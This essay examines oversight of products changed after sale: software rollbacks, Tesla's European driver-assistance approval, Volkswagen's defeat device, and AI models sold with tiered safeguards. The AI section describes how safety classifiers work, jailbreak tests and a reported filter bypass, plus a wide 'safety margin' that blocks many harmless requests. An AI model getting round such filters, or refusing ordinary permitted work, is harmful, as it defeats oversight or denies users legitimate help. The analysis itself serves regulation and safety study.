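A rollback plan deserves little weight until staff have tried it on the current version of the product. The useful evidence is the date of the last trial, how long it took, and whether the product worked properly afterwards. The time staff take to decide to roll back should count too. In Google's May incident, the rollback took 26 minutes, but engineers began it more than six hours after the first alert.

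In 2026, Cloudflare reported that it now releases most configuration changes gradually, including changes to the type of control flag involved in its December outage, and reverses them automatically if monitoring detects a problem. In April it held an emergency drill with more than 200 staff. A regulator could request the results of such a drill as easily as the written plan.

Removal dates are the easiest of these records to check. Kubernetes developers can note beside a flag the release in which they expect to remove it, and Hodgson describes teams that write a test that fails if a flag is still present after its date. Naming an owner also seems to help: *An Extended Model of Software Configuration* cites a study that linked ownership with shorter-lived flags. But a removal date makes sense only for a flag meant to be temporary. A permission flag may properly stay for years, so the company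 should instead set a date for retesting the code behind it, so that nobody switches on a function last tested several versions ago.

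## Driver assistance switched on in cars already sold

Tesla's supervised driving system, which RDW approved in April 2026, has tested Europe's rules for later activation in practice. Tesla called it FSD (Supervised) at the time, short for Full Self-Driving, and has since renamed it Tesla Assisted Driving. The system steers, brakes, changes lanes and turns at junctions, in towns and on motorways. The driver may let go of the wheel but must watch the road and be ready to take over at once.

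### An exemption from the driver-assistance rule

UN Regulation No. 171 did not allow all of this. Tesla's *Article 39*, a web page of evidence supporting the company's application, lists the exemptions it wanted. Tesla asked that the system be able to:

- start manoeuvres by itself on motorways without telling the driver to hold the wheel, provided it can monitor the driver visually
- do the same on other roads
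- start a manoeuvre even when it has just warned the driver to pay attention
- corner harder than the regulation permits
- exceed the detected speed limit in certain cases, to suit the surrounding traffic

Tesla also argued that rules based on fixed conditions don't suit its system, because a neural network trained on human driving chooses the car's path.

The application relied on Article 39 of the EU's main vehicle approval law, which allows an authority to approve new technology that conflicts with existing rules. The maker has to show that the technology is at least as safe as those rules require. According to Traficom (2026), Finland's transport agency, one country grants a provisional approval, which other member states may recognise for their own roads; approval for the whole EU needs the European Commission's authorisation, after a vote by member states in the Technical Committee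 – Motor Vehicles. Ford used the same article for a system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways, according to RDW.

If the Commission authorises the exemption, it must also adapt the general rules, which Traficom expects to take about two years. Every carmaker could then use the technology. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group, objects in *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* that the committee is therefore making a major policy decision in private when it votes on one product. This is a fair criticism of the procedure, but it has little bearing on whether this system is safe.

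### RDW's tests and the download

RDW examined the system for more than 18 months. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads, including busy city traffic and extreme weather, with over 1,000 test runs by RDW itself. RDW also used data from 1.8 million km that test cars had driven in Europe with the system. It compared this data with data from recent Tesla models without the system, checked how Tesla had collected the data, and had its own experts review Tesla's statistical analysis.

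RDW therefore tested the function switched on, before any ordinary owner had it.

The download also raised a question about the condition of the cars, because an authority can test the software on a sound car, but the cars that receive it later may be worn or modified. About 6,500 cars in Finland had the necessary hardware in June 2026, and they were roughly two years old. Traficom decided that owners would not usually need an inspection, since Tesla adds the system under the international rules on software updates and the approving authority has already assessed a car equipped with it. Traficom was still considering cars whose owners had made changes that require an inspection, such as unusual tyres or lowered suspension. It also looked at how the approval had dealt with wear, because Tesla's maintenance programme has no regular condition checks.

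RDW is temporarily requiring Tesla to report monthly instead of yearly. It can investigate further or impose measures on the company if the data justify it.

### Six hundred kilometres per car

By mid-June 2026, nearly 40,000 Teslas with the system had driven about 24 million km in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents", according to RDW. TecStudio's *RDW não precisou intervir em incidentes relevantes com direção assistida da Tesla* (2026) reported that, as of late November, RDW still had not needed to intervene over a relevant incident.

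RDW's June statement does not define a relevant incident or specify whether the system was on for all 24 million km. The total averages 600 km per car over about ten weeks, which is low for all of a car's driving. It may therefore include only the distance driven with the system on, but some owners probably received the download late, which would also lower the average.

The figure is useful evidence that the system didn't cause frequent serious trouble, but it is much weaker evidence about rare events. If an event has not happened over a given distance, a common rule of thumb puts the highest plausible rate, with 95% confidence, at three divided by that distance. For 24 million km, that upper limit is one relevant incident every 8 million km.

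Suppose ordinary drivers have one fatal crash every 200 million km, roughly the rate in the safer European countries. A system as safe as those drivers would have an 89% chance of driving 24 million km without a fatal crash. A system five times as dangerous would still have a 55% chance. To rule out a rate worse than the ordinary drivers', the cars would need to drive about 600 million km without a fatal crash, which would take the Dutch fleet more than four years at its early pace.

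Who investigates a crash matters too. ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) points out that Europe has no independent crash investigator like the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

### Comparing cars with and without the system

Tesla has offered regulators several comparisons, each of which has a different flaw:

| Comparison | Driving with the system | Driving without it | Differences apart from the system |
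|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla's headline US figures | Teslas, counting crashes that set off an airbag | All US vehicles, counting much milder crashes too | Severity of crashes, age and type of vehicle |
| Tesla's North American fleet study | Owners' Teslas with the system on | Owners' Teslas under manual control | Weather, traffic, time of day and difficulty of the road |
| Tesla's European study | Test cars with Tesla's professional drivers | Teslas with ordinary owners | Training of the driver, and a small sample |

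Tesla's headline figures are the least useful. Tesla told Swedish officials that cars using the system travel more than seven times as far between crashes as the average American driver, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators* (2026). The comparison mixes severe and mild crashes, and it sets Teslas with an average age of 4.1 years against American vehicles with an average age of 12.8, as newmobility.news' *Reuters: Tesla used misleading safety data to win FSD approval in Europe* (2026) notes. Newer cars have better crash-avoidance equipment whoever is driving. RDW told Reuters that it "does not rely on marketing claims or external statistics" and does its own tests. It also denied that Tesla had given it misleading data, according to NL Times' *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving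 safety data* (2026).

The fleet study is better because it compares Teslas with Teslas. It found that Teslas with the system on had 40% to 69% fewer major collisions, depending on the type of road, than manually driven Teslas with active safety features. But Tesla acknowledges that it could not control for weather, traffic density or time of day, and that the results are associations, not estimates of cause.

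Suppose, for example, that people crash once per million km in good weather and three times per million km in bad weather, and that the system is exactly as safe as they are in both. If 90% of the distance driven with the system is in good weather, but only 60% of the distance driven manually, the system will have 1.2 crashes per million km and manual driving 1.8. The system would appear to prevent a third of crashes, but the difference would come entirely from the weather.

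Tesla's European sample was too small to compare crash rates. *Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech* (2026), a later Reuters investigation carried by Claims Journal, reports that Tesla instead used proxies such as hard braking, hard cornering, horn use and infrequent indicator use. Seven traffic safety researchers reviewed Tesla's study for Reuters. They considered hard braking a better proxy than horn use, but thought its relation to crash rates was not well established. All seven said the study provided no evidence that the system prevents fatal crashes.

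RDW's comparison probably shares some of these limits. It used European data and avoided the problem of age by using recent cars, but the cars with the system were test vehicles because ordinary owners could not use it before April. A trained driver who knows how the system behaves may take over sooner than an owner who has used it without trouble for six months. ETSC's *Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) asked how RDW had assessed overreliance during prolonged use, and cited an NTSB finding that overreliance had contributed to two fatal crashes involving assisted driving in the United States.

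All these comparisons measure the system and its driver together. This is appropriate for a product that requires supervision, but a low crash rate might be due to good software or to drivers who correct its mistakes. If drivers become less attentive, the rate could rise even if the software stays the same.

Because Tesla can enable the system by download, it could run a much fairer experiment. It could enable the system for a random half of a group of owners who all want it, then compare all the driving each half does over the next few months, whether or not the system is on. The owners' choice of when to use it would then no longer distort the result. Deaths would still be too rare to compare, but insurance claims and minor collisions might be common enough.

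### The sealed safety file

RDW has not published its test results or the standard the system had to meet. Reuters' *Pressured by Tesla, European regulators keep 'Full Self-Driving' safety data secret* describes correspondence in which, from late 2024, Tesla pressed for confidentiality. In April 2025 a Tesla employee told RDW that the company could not supply more information until it knew how RDW would keep a particular document from the public. RDW told Reuters that it makes its own decisions about trade secrets and has not withheld information at Tesla's request. Regulators in six other European countries also declined to release data on the system's testing or performance.

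Secrecy makes it hard to judge even RDW's summary of its findings. In April RDW described the system as "safer than other driver assistance systems", and in June as "at least as safe", a considerably weaker claim. Outsiders have no data to check either claim. Oliver Carsten, a professor of transport safety at the University of Leeds, told Reuters that he saw no reason why details of the tests and Tesla's performance could not be public. He has a good case, because test conditions, pass marks and the number of failures would reveal little about how Tesla trains its network.

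Regulators in other countries have seen some of the file. Norway's road authority reviewed Dutch data and told drivers that Tesla's public statistics make the cars look safer than the data regulators have. This supports RDW's statement that it did not simply adopt Tesla's marketing figures.

Reuters also found that Tesla had repeatedly tried to make RDW's examination less intensive, and had some success in setting the terms and methods of the tests. Five experts on automated vehicle regulation who read the exchanges raised concerns about RDW's impartiality. RDW replied that contact with a manufacturer is a routine part of an assessment and does not compromise its independence. Some contact is unavoidable, because only the maker can explain how a new system works. Publishing the test plan would be a simple way to show who designed it.

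### A lower speed margin and a postponed vote

Several governments objected to the system's speed settings. Drivers could set a margin of up to 50% above the detected limit, which would allow the car to drive at 75 km/h in a 50 km/h zone. The stated reason for the margin, according to Traficom, was that the system sometimes misreads limits and would otherwise drive too slowly. Traficom noted that the margin also lets drivers speed deliberately. A separate function adjusted the car's speed to other traffic when the detected limit was uncertain. Tesla supported this function with evidence that the car drove no faster than the median of the surrounding traffic in 98% of high-speed cases in its sample, but this does not answer the objection if that traffic was speeding too.

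In *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026), ETSC called on member states to reject both functions. Mannes and Roy report in *Sweden may oppose Tesla's supervised self-driving tech in Europe over speeding concerns* that a Swedish transport authority had already recommended voting against the system unless Tesla disabled its ability to exceed the speed limit.

On 3 November, RDW approved changes that Tesla had requested. *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, lists them. The maximum margin fell to 10% and now returns to zero each time the car starts, other speed functions are off by default, and the car displays the new name. Tesla delivers the changes by download. RDW concluded that they would not harm the system's operation or have unexpected effects, and that it did not need to amend the approval.

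That seems reasonable for a change that narrows what the car may do, since RDW had already assessed the wider range. But if the approval documents still allow the old margin, it is less clear what would stop a later update from restoring it. Tesla would have to assess and record such an update, and RDW would probably object, but an amended approval would have made clear that the old margin was no longer allowed.

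The need for votes created most of the pressure for these changes. Germany had promised its support if Tesla renamed the system and limited the margin to 10%. Finland, which had raised many doubts in June, recognised the Dutch approval in November (Vimal, 2026, *Finland approves Tesla driver assistance system*).

EU-wide approval needs the support of 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the population. Prior (2026) counted 12 of the 15 in *Tesla (NASDAQ: TSLA) Sits Three EU Votes Short Of FSD Approval*, after Italy's endorsement in November. Such counts are uncertain because a country can recognise the approval at home without committing to vote for it across the EU. Just Auto reported that Estonia had recognised it by June but had not decided how to vote. France announced in July that it would not approve the system as it then stood, citing speeding and weak driver monitoring.

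The committee discussed the system at two meetings without voting. San Vicente (2026) reports in *Tesla FSD* that the next meeting was moved from 1 December to 7 December, and then to 15 December. A vote is possible on that date, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026). In early December, the Commission confirmed that Tesla must make further safety changes before EU-wide approval, according to Jakobi in *Tesla Assisted Driving*.

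### Rolling stops and recalls in the United States

American owners received such functions without prior approval. In October 2020, Tesla began releasing a test version of its driving software with a "rolling stop" function. If the driver had enabled it and the car detected no relevant traffic, pedestrians or cyclists, the car could pass a stop sign at up to 5.6 miles per hour (9 km/h), which is illegal in most of the country. After meetings with NHTSA in January 2022, Tesla recalled 53,822 cars and disabled the function with a software download. Tesla told the agency it knew of no crashes caused by the function.

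The recall was quick and cheap once Tesla had agreed to it, but by then the rolling-stop function had been available for about 15 months. An authority reviewing a list of new functions might have rejected it at once, although the Dutch case gives some reason for doubt. RDW approved a setting that helped drivers exceed the speed limit by 50%, and Tesla reduced it about seven months later, after other governments objected. Advance approval gave those governments a chance to insist on a change before the system reached their roads, a chance no American state had with the rolling stop.

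Later recalls involved faults that were harder to fix. In February 2023, Tesla recalled about 363,000 cars because the test software could behave unsafely at junctions, for example by driving straight on from a turn-only lane. In December 2023, it recalled about 2 million cars because the controls on its simpler Autosteer function might not prevent misuse. Four months later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into the software remedy for the December recall, after crashes in cars that had received it. Owners had to opt in to part of the remedy, and drivers could easily reverse that part. A regulator that accepts a software remedy therefore needs to know who can switch it off.

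NHTSA is also investigating whether the US version of the supervised system ignores red lights and whether it fails to warn drivers when glare or other conditions impair its cameras. ETSC asked RDW how it had taken these investigations into account. RDW has stressed that the American and European versions are not comparable. That is a fair reason not to assume that the European version has the same faults, but it also weakens Tesla's application, because much of its crash evidence comes from North America.

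Recall also depends on finding out what happened in a crash. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, reports that two fatal crashes in the United States involved Teslas that were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged, and that Tesla redacted the reasons from the public reports.

### Volkswagen's software for passing the test

Volkswagen's diesel cars showed that software can also defeat an approval test by behaving differently on the road. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of using a *defeat device*, software that detected an emissions test from signs such as the car's speed and the position of the steering wheel. The software let the emission controls work fully only during the test, and in normal driving the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.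 Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

In 2016, the EU began requiring carmakers to describe in detail and justify to approval authorities every way a car changes its emission controls according to conditions. This requirement makes concealment easier to punish, but it cannot ensure honesty. Volkswagen had not complied with American rules that already required disclosure. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the gap between its cars' laboratory and road emissions by measuring emissions on the road.

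RDW's road tests offer some protection against software of this kind, because the cars drove in ordinary traffic as well as on a track. A disclosure duty would be harder to apply to Tesla's system than to a diesel engine. Tesla can list the settings around its neural network, such as the speed margin and the thresholds for warning an inattentive driver, but not every condition under which the network drives differently, because no engineer wrote those conditions down.

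## One AI model released with different safeguards for different users

The settings around a neural network matter even more when the developer uses them to decide which customers get which abilities. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one language model as two products. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, but a weaker model answered requests on certain dangerous subjects instead. Claude Mythos 5 had the same weights and fewer safeguards. At first, Anthropic offered it only to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme that in April had given cybersecurity teams and infrastructure companies an earlier model of the same class.

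Anthropic can lift the safeguards one field at a time. According to its launch announcement, Anthropic gave Glasswing partners the model without the cybersecurity safeguards. It planned to give some biologists a version with the cybersecurity safeguards but without the biology and chemistry ones.

### How requests reach the weaker model

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report on the two models, describes the cybersecurity filter. A small detector called a probe monitors the model's internal activity in every conversation. If it detects something suspicious, it passes the conversation to a safety classifier, which is itself a language model, and the two results together determine whether the response is blocked. This screening means that the classifier, which uses more compute than the probe, has to run on only a small part of the traffic.

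Fable 5 has such filters for four subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, the building of frontier AI models, and *distillation*, in which someone collects a model's answers in bulk to train a competing model.

The response to a blocked request depends on how the customer reaches the model. In Anthropic's own apps, Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable model at the time, answers instead, and the user sees a notice. A company using the API gets a refusal with a reason, unless it has opted into automatic fallback or written its own. The name "Fable 5" therefore covers several slightly different products, and testing one doesn't fully show how the others behave.

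### The safety margin

Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers to block many harmless requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the classifiers block requests that are clearly dangerous, requests that could be for attack or defence, and a band of requests that are probably harmless, called the *safety margin*. A wider margin makes it less likely that a dangerous request will get through, and Anthropic made it much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

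At launch, the safeguards affected fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but nearly all of the affected users were probably doing nothing wrong. If one session in 10,000 were malicious, filters that triggered in 5% of sessions would stop 500 sessions in every 10,000, and at least 499 of those would be harmless.

Individual users' experiences also differ widely from the average. Someone building an online shop might never see the weaker model, while a biologist would have seen it constantly, because Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Axios (*Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*) that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch and expected to reduce the unnecessary blocks later.

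There is a good argument for such a broad block in biology. Anthropic tested the model on predicting how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, a useful step in designing gene therapies. The model did better than specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not trained it for this task. A developer that keeps finding abilities it did not aim for can't write a complete list of what to block. Unlike a narrow filter, a block on the whole field gives some protection against capabilities that nobody has detected yet.

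### Tests of the model and tests of the filters

Anthropic tested what the model could do with the safeguards off, and separately tested how hard the safeguards were to get round. The second kind of test looks for *jailbreaks*, techniques for bypassing safeguards. A *universal* jailbreak opens up a whole class of harmful tasks, and a narrow one opens up only a particular task. The main cybersecurity results were:

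| Test | What the testers used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Writing working attacks on a simplified part of the Firefox browser | Mythos 5, safeguards off | Success in 88.4% of attempts, against 8.8% for Opus 4.8 |
| Simulated attack on a company network, by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) | Early versions of Mythos 5 | Complete success in 6 of 10 attempts |
| Filter's response to a standard set of attack tasks | Fable 5's safeguards | Flagged 407 of 410 attempts |
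| Public contest to break the filters | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, two narrow jailbreaks |
| Private contest to break the filters | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions, no jailbreaks |
| Automated attacker on short, mostly simple tasks | Fable 5 | Completed 5% of tasks, against 57% for Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards |
| Attack on the filters by AISI | Fable 5's final safeguards | Jailbreak for single questions within hours; for some multi-step tasks after about two more days |

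Without the filters, the public would get a model about ten times as likely to succeed at the task in the first row as the model that normally answers such requests.

Several of these tests used a close relative of the product. In its launch announcement, Anthropic reported more than 1,000 hours of outside testing without a universal jailbreak. That figure matches the one for the public contest, in which people attacked Opus 4.8. Anthropic acknowledges that the contest's safeguards were similar but not identical to the product's, and that contestants could not automate their attacks through the API or rewind a conversation after a block. Its human-led biology tests mostly used an earlier version of the model, trained not to refuse. Anthropic did not directly compare that version with the final one, though it expected the dangerous abilities to be broadly similar. These substitutes are reasonable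 when time is short, but an approving authority would want at least a small test comparing each one with the model on sale.

AISI was still attacking the filters when Anthropic released the model. The institute warned that its results were interim and that the time it had taken did not measure how Fable 5's safeguards compared with others.

Anthropic set itself something like an acceptance criterion, expecting the classifiers to hold for "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". Whether they met it depends on what counts as a failure. AISI got a harmful answer past them within hours, but they had held against universal jailbreaks up to the day of release.

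The biology decision rested even more on judgement. Anthropic treated the model as able to help people with basic scientific training make known biological or chemical weapons. It concluded that the model did not reach the next threshold, which was being able to replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". It still added the broad biology filter, a cautious choice that also made the threshold's exact position matter less for the public product.

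Anthropic made all these decisions itself. Under its policy, subject experts write up their findings, colleagues comment, and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision. US law did not require anyone else's approval, and the executive order of 2 June had made government testing before release voluntary.

Outsiders could check the public product more easily than the restricted one. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had ranked Fable 5 with fallback to Opus 4.8, but no independent evaluations of Mythos 5 were available at press time. The Fable 5 ranking measures the filtered system, so it can't show what the filters block.

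### The reported bypass and the export controls

On 12 June, three days after the release, the US government placed export controls on both models. It had learned that researchers at Amazon had reported a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The order barred foreign nationals inside and outside the United States from using the models, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

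Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the administration's public explanation was that hostile actors might jailbreak the models. Sobhan (2026) adds in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that officials feared misuse by military or intelligence agencies in China, Russia and other countries. These concerns are serious, but they apply to any powerful model behind a filter, and they don't explain how bad a bypass has to be before the government should withdraw a product.

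Anthropic accepted that the bypass worked but denied that it exposed any ability unique to the model. It reran the report's cases on weaker models already available, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and found that they could produce the same results. It argued that the researchers had got through requests in the safety margin, but not the dangerous requests the margin was meant to guard against.

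This is a strong argument if the tests were sound, because a bypass that yields only what people can get elsewhere adds little danger. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result, and the argument applies only to what the researchers demonstrated. Someone who finds one gap in a filter may be able to widen it, as AISI did when it extended a jailbreak from single questions to longer tasks. Even if the government accepted Anthropic's account of the report, it could reasonably have wanted time to find out whether this bypass could be extended too.

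Anthropic then trained a new classifier to target the reported technique. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that it blocked the technique "in over 99% of cases". But attackers can try again. If 1% of attempts got through and each attempt were independent, 100 attempts would give an attacker a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. However, repeated attempts make an attacker easier to notice, and Anthropic says that what gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker. The new classifier also blocked more harmless requests during routine programming.

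The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the US Department of Commerce, examined the old and new safeguards. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's own testers thought highly of the safeguards in place when the government ordered the restrictions. The finding would carry more weight if CAISI had described its tests itself.

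The government let the restricted model, Mythos 5, return first, approving it on 26 June for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick set out the conditions in a letter seen by Reuters and summarised by Sobhan. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to cooperate on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. The department could reimpose restrictions if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. CAISI had tested the product, but the conditions for its return mostly concerned the company's procedures, and none required the filters to reach a particular test result.

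The episode resembled a product approval in that the government could stop the product, examine it and set terms for its return. But the government acted under an export law, and users had no published standard for judging when it might happen again. Some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch". OpenAI also limited its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners at the government's request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this was not "quite the process that we think is optimal".

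### A proposed scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic blamed part of the trouble on the lack of an agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it began drafting a scale with four criteria:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools, including weaker AI models, already offer.
- **Breadth:** how many different kinds of attack the same technique helps with.
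- **Ease of weaponization:** how much skill and how many attempts someone needs to turn it into an attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily someone could obtain the technique.

The scale would have helped in June because it separates the two questions in dispute, which were whether someone had bypassed the filter and what they gained by doing so. By Anthropic's account, the reported bypass would have scored very low on capability gain. The government could have accepted that score and still worried about breadth.

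A score would also go out of date. Discoverability can rise overnight if someone posts the technique online. Capability gain falls as rival models improve, so a jailbreak rated serious in June might be rated minor by December even though nobody had fixed it. Lowering the rating makes sense for measuring how much one product adds to the danger, but if every developer reasoned this way, each could excuse its own jailbreaks on the grounds that rival models offer similar capabilities.

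The June proposal lacked what an authority would need most, a table of scores and required responses. For the most severe class, Anthropic promised to start deploying countermeasures as soon as it had confirmed the severity. Its example was a jailbreak that someone was already using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks. An approval that waited for such an attack would be of little use. The proposal also didn't specify who assigns the score when the developer and the government disagree.

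### Later changes to the safeguards

Anthropic kept adjusting the safeguards after the launch:

| Date in 2026 | Change | Who decided | Evidence made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 11 June | A hidden limit on AI-development requests became a visible switch to a weaker model | Anthropic | A note in the system card's changelog |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returned with a stricter cybersecurity classifier | Anthropic and the Commerce Department | Block rate for the reported technique, and Anthropic's account of CAISI's view |
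| 7 August | Fable 5 began to answer far more questions about biology | Anthropic, after consulting experts | Fall in the number of blocks |
| September | The new Fable 5.1 could look for software vulnerabilities, but not write attacks that use them | Anthropic | Summary of its own and outside tests |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 replaced the earlier models | Anthropic | A new system card |

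The first change, made within two days of the launch, corrected a mistake by replacing a hidden limit with the same kind of visible fallback Anthropic used for other subjects. Anthropic had disclosed in the original system card that Fable 5 would limit help with building frontier AI models, but users would not be able to tell when this was happening. According to the original text, quoted in Willison (2026), a software developer's blog, Anthropic would make Fable 5 less effective rather than switch to another model. Its methods would include altering the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity or adding a small amount of extra training. The company estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

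Hidden limits are a particular problem for approval. An outside tester who asked Fable 5 to design part of a training system might have received a deliberately weakened answer and recorded it as the model's best. Although the limits affected only a small share of traffic, testers of dangerous capabilities are especially likely to send unusual requests. With a visible fallback, they at least know they need another way to test the model.

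The biology change in August was larger. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, asked internal and external experts for comments, and retrained the classifier on new data produced from the rules. In testing, biology requests went to the weaker model about 85% less often. Fable 5 could now help with questions about symptoms, lab results and biology lessons, while requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to an Opus model.

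To judge this change, an authority would need to know how many more harmless requests get through and how many more dangerous ones do. Anthropic gave the first figure as 85%. For the second, it said only that it had verified that the new classifier would "generally" still trigger on harmful and dual-use research. FDA expects both figures from the maker of its hypothetical patient monitor. There may be good security reasons not to publish the miss rate of a biological weapons filter, but they don't apply to giving it to a regulator in confidence.

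The same update shows that the fallback model can also change. At launch, blocked biology requests went to Opus 4.8, but by August they went to the newer Opus 5. Anthropic says that Opus 5 lacks Fable 5's level of biological capability, but what a blocked user receives still depends on which model answers. A developer could gradually weaken the protection by improving the weaker fallback model, even if it left the filter unchanged.

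In September Anthropic changed the model and the filter together. Its *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 models, dated 1 September, again describes one model released in two forms. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that users of its programming tool could expect about 60% fewer interventions from the cybersecurity safeguards, partly because the public model could now search for vulnerabilities. Two outside organisations tested the new safeguards, and the security company Gray Swan ran automated tests. Anthropic reported no evidence of a "critical-severity" jailbreak, whereas in June it had reported no *universal* jailbreak. These are different standards, so the two statements don't show whether the safeguards became stronger or weaker.

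Anthropic relaxed another safeguard at the same time. In June it had required itself to keep all traffic to these models for 30 days so that it could detect new jailbreaks and attacks spread over many requests. In September it announced a replacement system in which business customers would store the data themselves. Until that system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with no data retention, so Anthropic gave up part of its monitoring in the meantime. It may have judged these customers to be low-risk.

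Access to Mythos also widened. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced that Enterprise customers could use Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code for weaknesses and suggests repairs. This gave them some of the benefit of the restricted model without letting them ask it for anything they liked. Vetted biologists began to get access to Mythos 5.1 through a programme that Anthropic had set up with the US government, so the government was now involved in choosing users as well as testing the product.

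Anthropic kept the same arrangement for the November models (*Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026) and expanded the programmes through which organisations could apply for Mythos. Because these were new models, the tests of Fable 5 could no longer establish their capabilities. In one biology exercise, graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the model did not cross the next biology threshold, but asks what higher number would have. He says the method is to gather a lot of data and then decide by "vibes", though he thinks this usually leads to good decisions. He is right to ask, because without an acceptance criterion fixed in advance, results can keep rising without ever having to trigger anything.

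### OpenAI's filters and its permissive variant

OpenAI controls access to its cybersecurity capabilities in a similar way, but with one important difference. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), published on 7 May, sets out three levels:

| Level | What changes | Intended work |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Standard safeguards | General use |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber | Classifiers block less for verified defenders | Checking code, studying malicious software and testing repairs |
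| GPT-5.5-Cyber | OpenAI trained this variant to be more permissive | Authorised attacks on an organisation's own systems, to find weaknesses |

In OpenAI's example, the standard model refuses to write a demonstration of a published software flaw. At the second level, the model writes it so that a defender can check whether a repair works, but refuses to run it against a live system. GPT-5.5-Cyber does both. OpenAI says safeguards at the trusted level still block activities such as stealing passwords and deploying malicious software.

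OpenAI vets applicants before admitting them, but a thief who stole an approved user's account would have the same access as that user. From 1 June, OpenAI also required individuals who used its most capable and permissive cybersecurity models to turn on stronger account protection, which makes it harder for criminals to trick them into revealing their login details. Organisations could instead confirm that their own login systems offered similar protection.

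Identity checks can show that a user works for a security company, but not that the computer the user wants to attack belongs to a client who has agreed to the attack. OpenAI acknowledges that wider access depends on being more confident about which systems users are targeting and whether they have permission.

The second and third levels raise different problems for approval. When OpenAI lowers the filters for a customer, the model stays the same, so earlier tests of its abilities with the filters off still apply. OpenAI can also reverse the change by restoring the filters. Training a permissive variant, however, produces new weights. OpenAI did not intend the first version to be much more capable than GPT-5.5, and it may well not be, but further training can also change other behaviour. Only new tests can show whether it has.

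A permissive variant is also more dangerous if its weights are stolen. A thief would have to train away an ordinary model's refusals, but OpenAI has already done part of that work in GPT-5.5-Cyber. But a variant can also be more useful to defenders, because looser filters don't help if the model itself still refuses. The trade-off seems acceptable for a small group of vetted users if the developer tests and protects the variant as a separate model.

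### Approving the model apart from its safeguards

Anthropic's separate tests suggest that an authority could make one finding about what a model like Fable 5 can do with the safeguards off, and another about how well the safeguards keep that ability from the public. The first finding should remain useful until the weights change or someone finds a better way to use the model, but the second can go out of date much sooner. In the three months after its launch, Fable 5 got a new cybersecurity classifier, a new biology classifier, a different fallback model for biology and looser data rules, none of which required new weights.

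Keeping the findings separate would also have allowed a more precise response in June. The reported bypass concerned Fable 5's safeguards and provided very little evidence about the risk from Mythos 5, because Anthropic had already lifted the cybersecurity safeguards for Mythos 5's users. With separate approvals, the government could have suspended Fable 5, the public product, and let the vetted defenders keep using Mythos 5, unless it had other concerns about them. Instead, it suspended both and later restored the defenders' access first.

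An authority would have to assess the safeguards before approving the weights. Anthropic thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help a well-resourced group develop biological weapons. It also thought that a determined and sophisticated state would have a significant chance of bypassing the safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. Classifiers on Anthropic's servers can't prevent that, so any finding about the safeguards has to cover the company's protection of the weights.

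For Mythos 5, most of the protection in cybersecurity comes from the choice of users. An approval would have to cover how Anthropic selects them, how they secure their accounts and what happens when an employee with access leaves, none of which can be assessed by testing the model.

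## Measurements of how much models gain after release

A model's capabilities with its safeguards off may grow through *post-training enhancements*, which are improvements made after the main training at a small fraction of its cost. Language models usually acquire added capabilities this way, and many of these enhancements leave the weights unchanged.

### Kinds of enhancement and their costs

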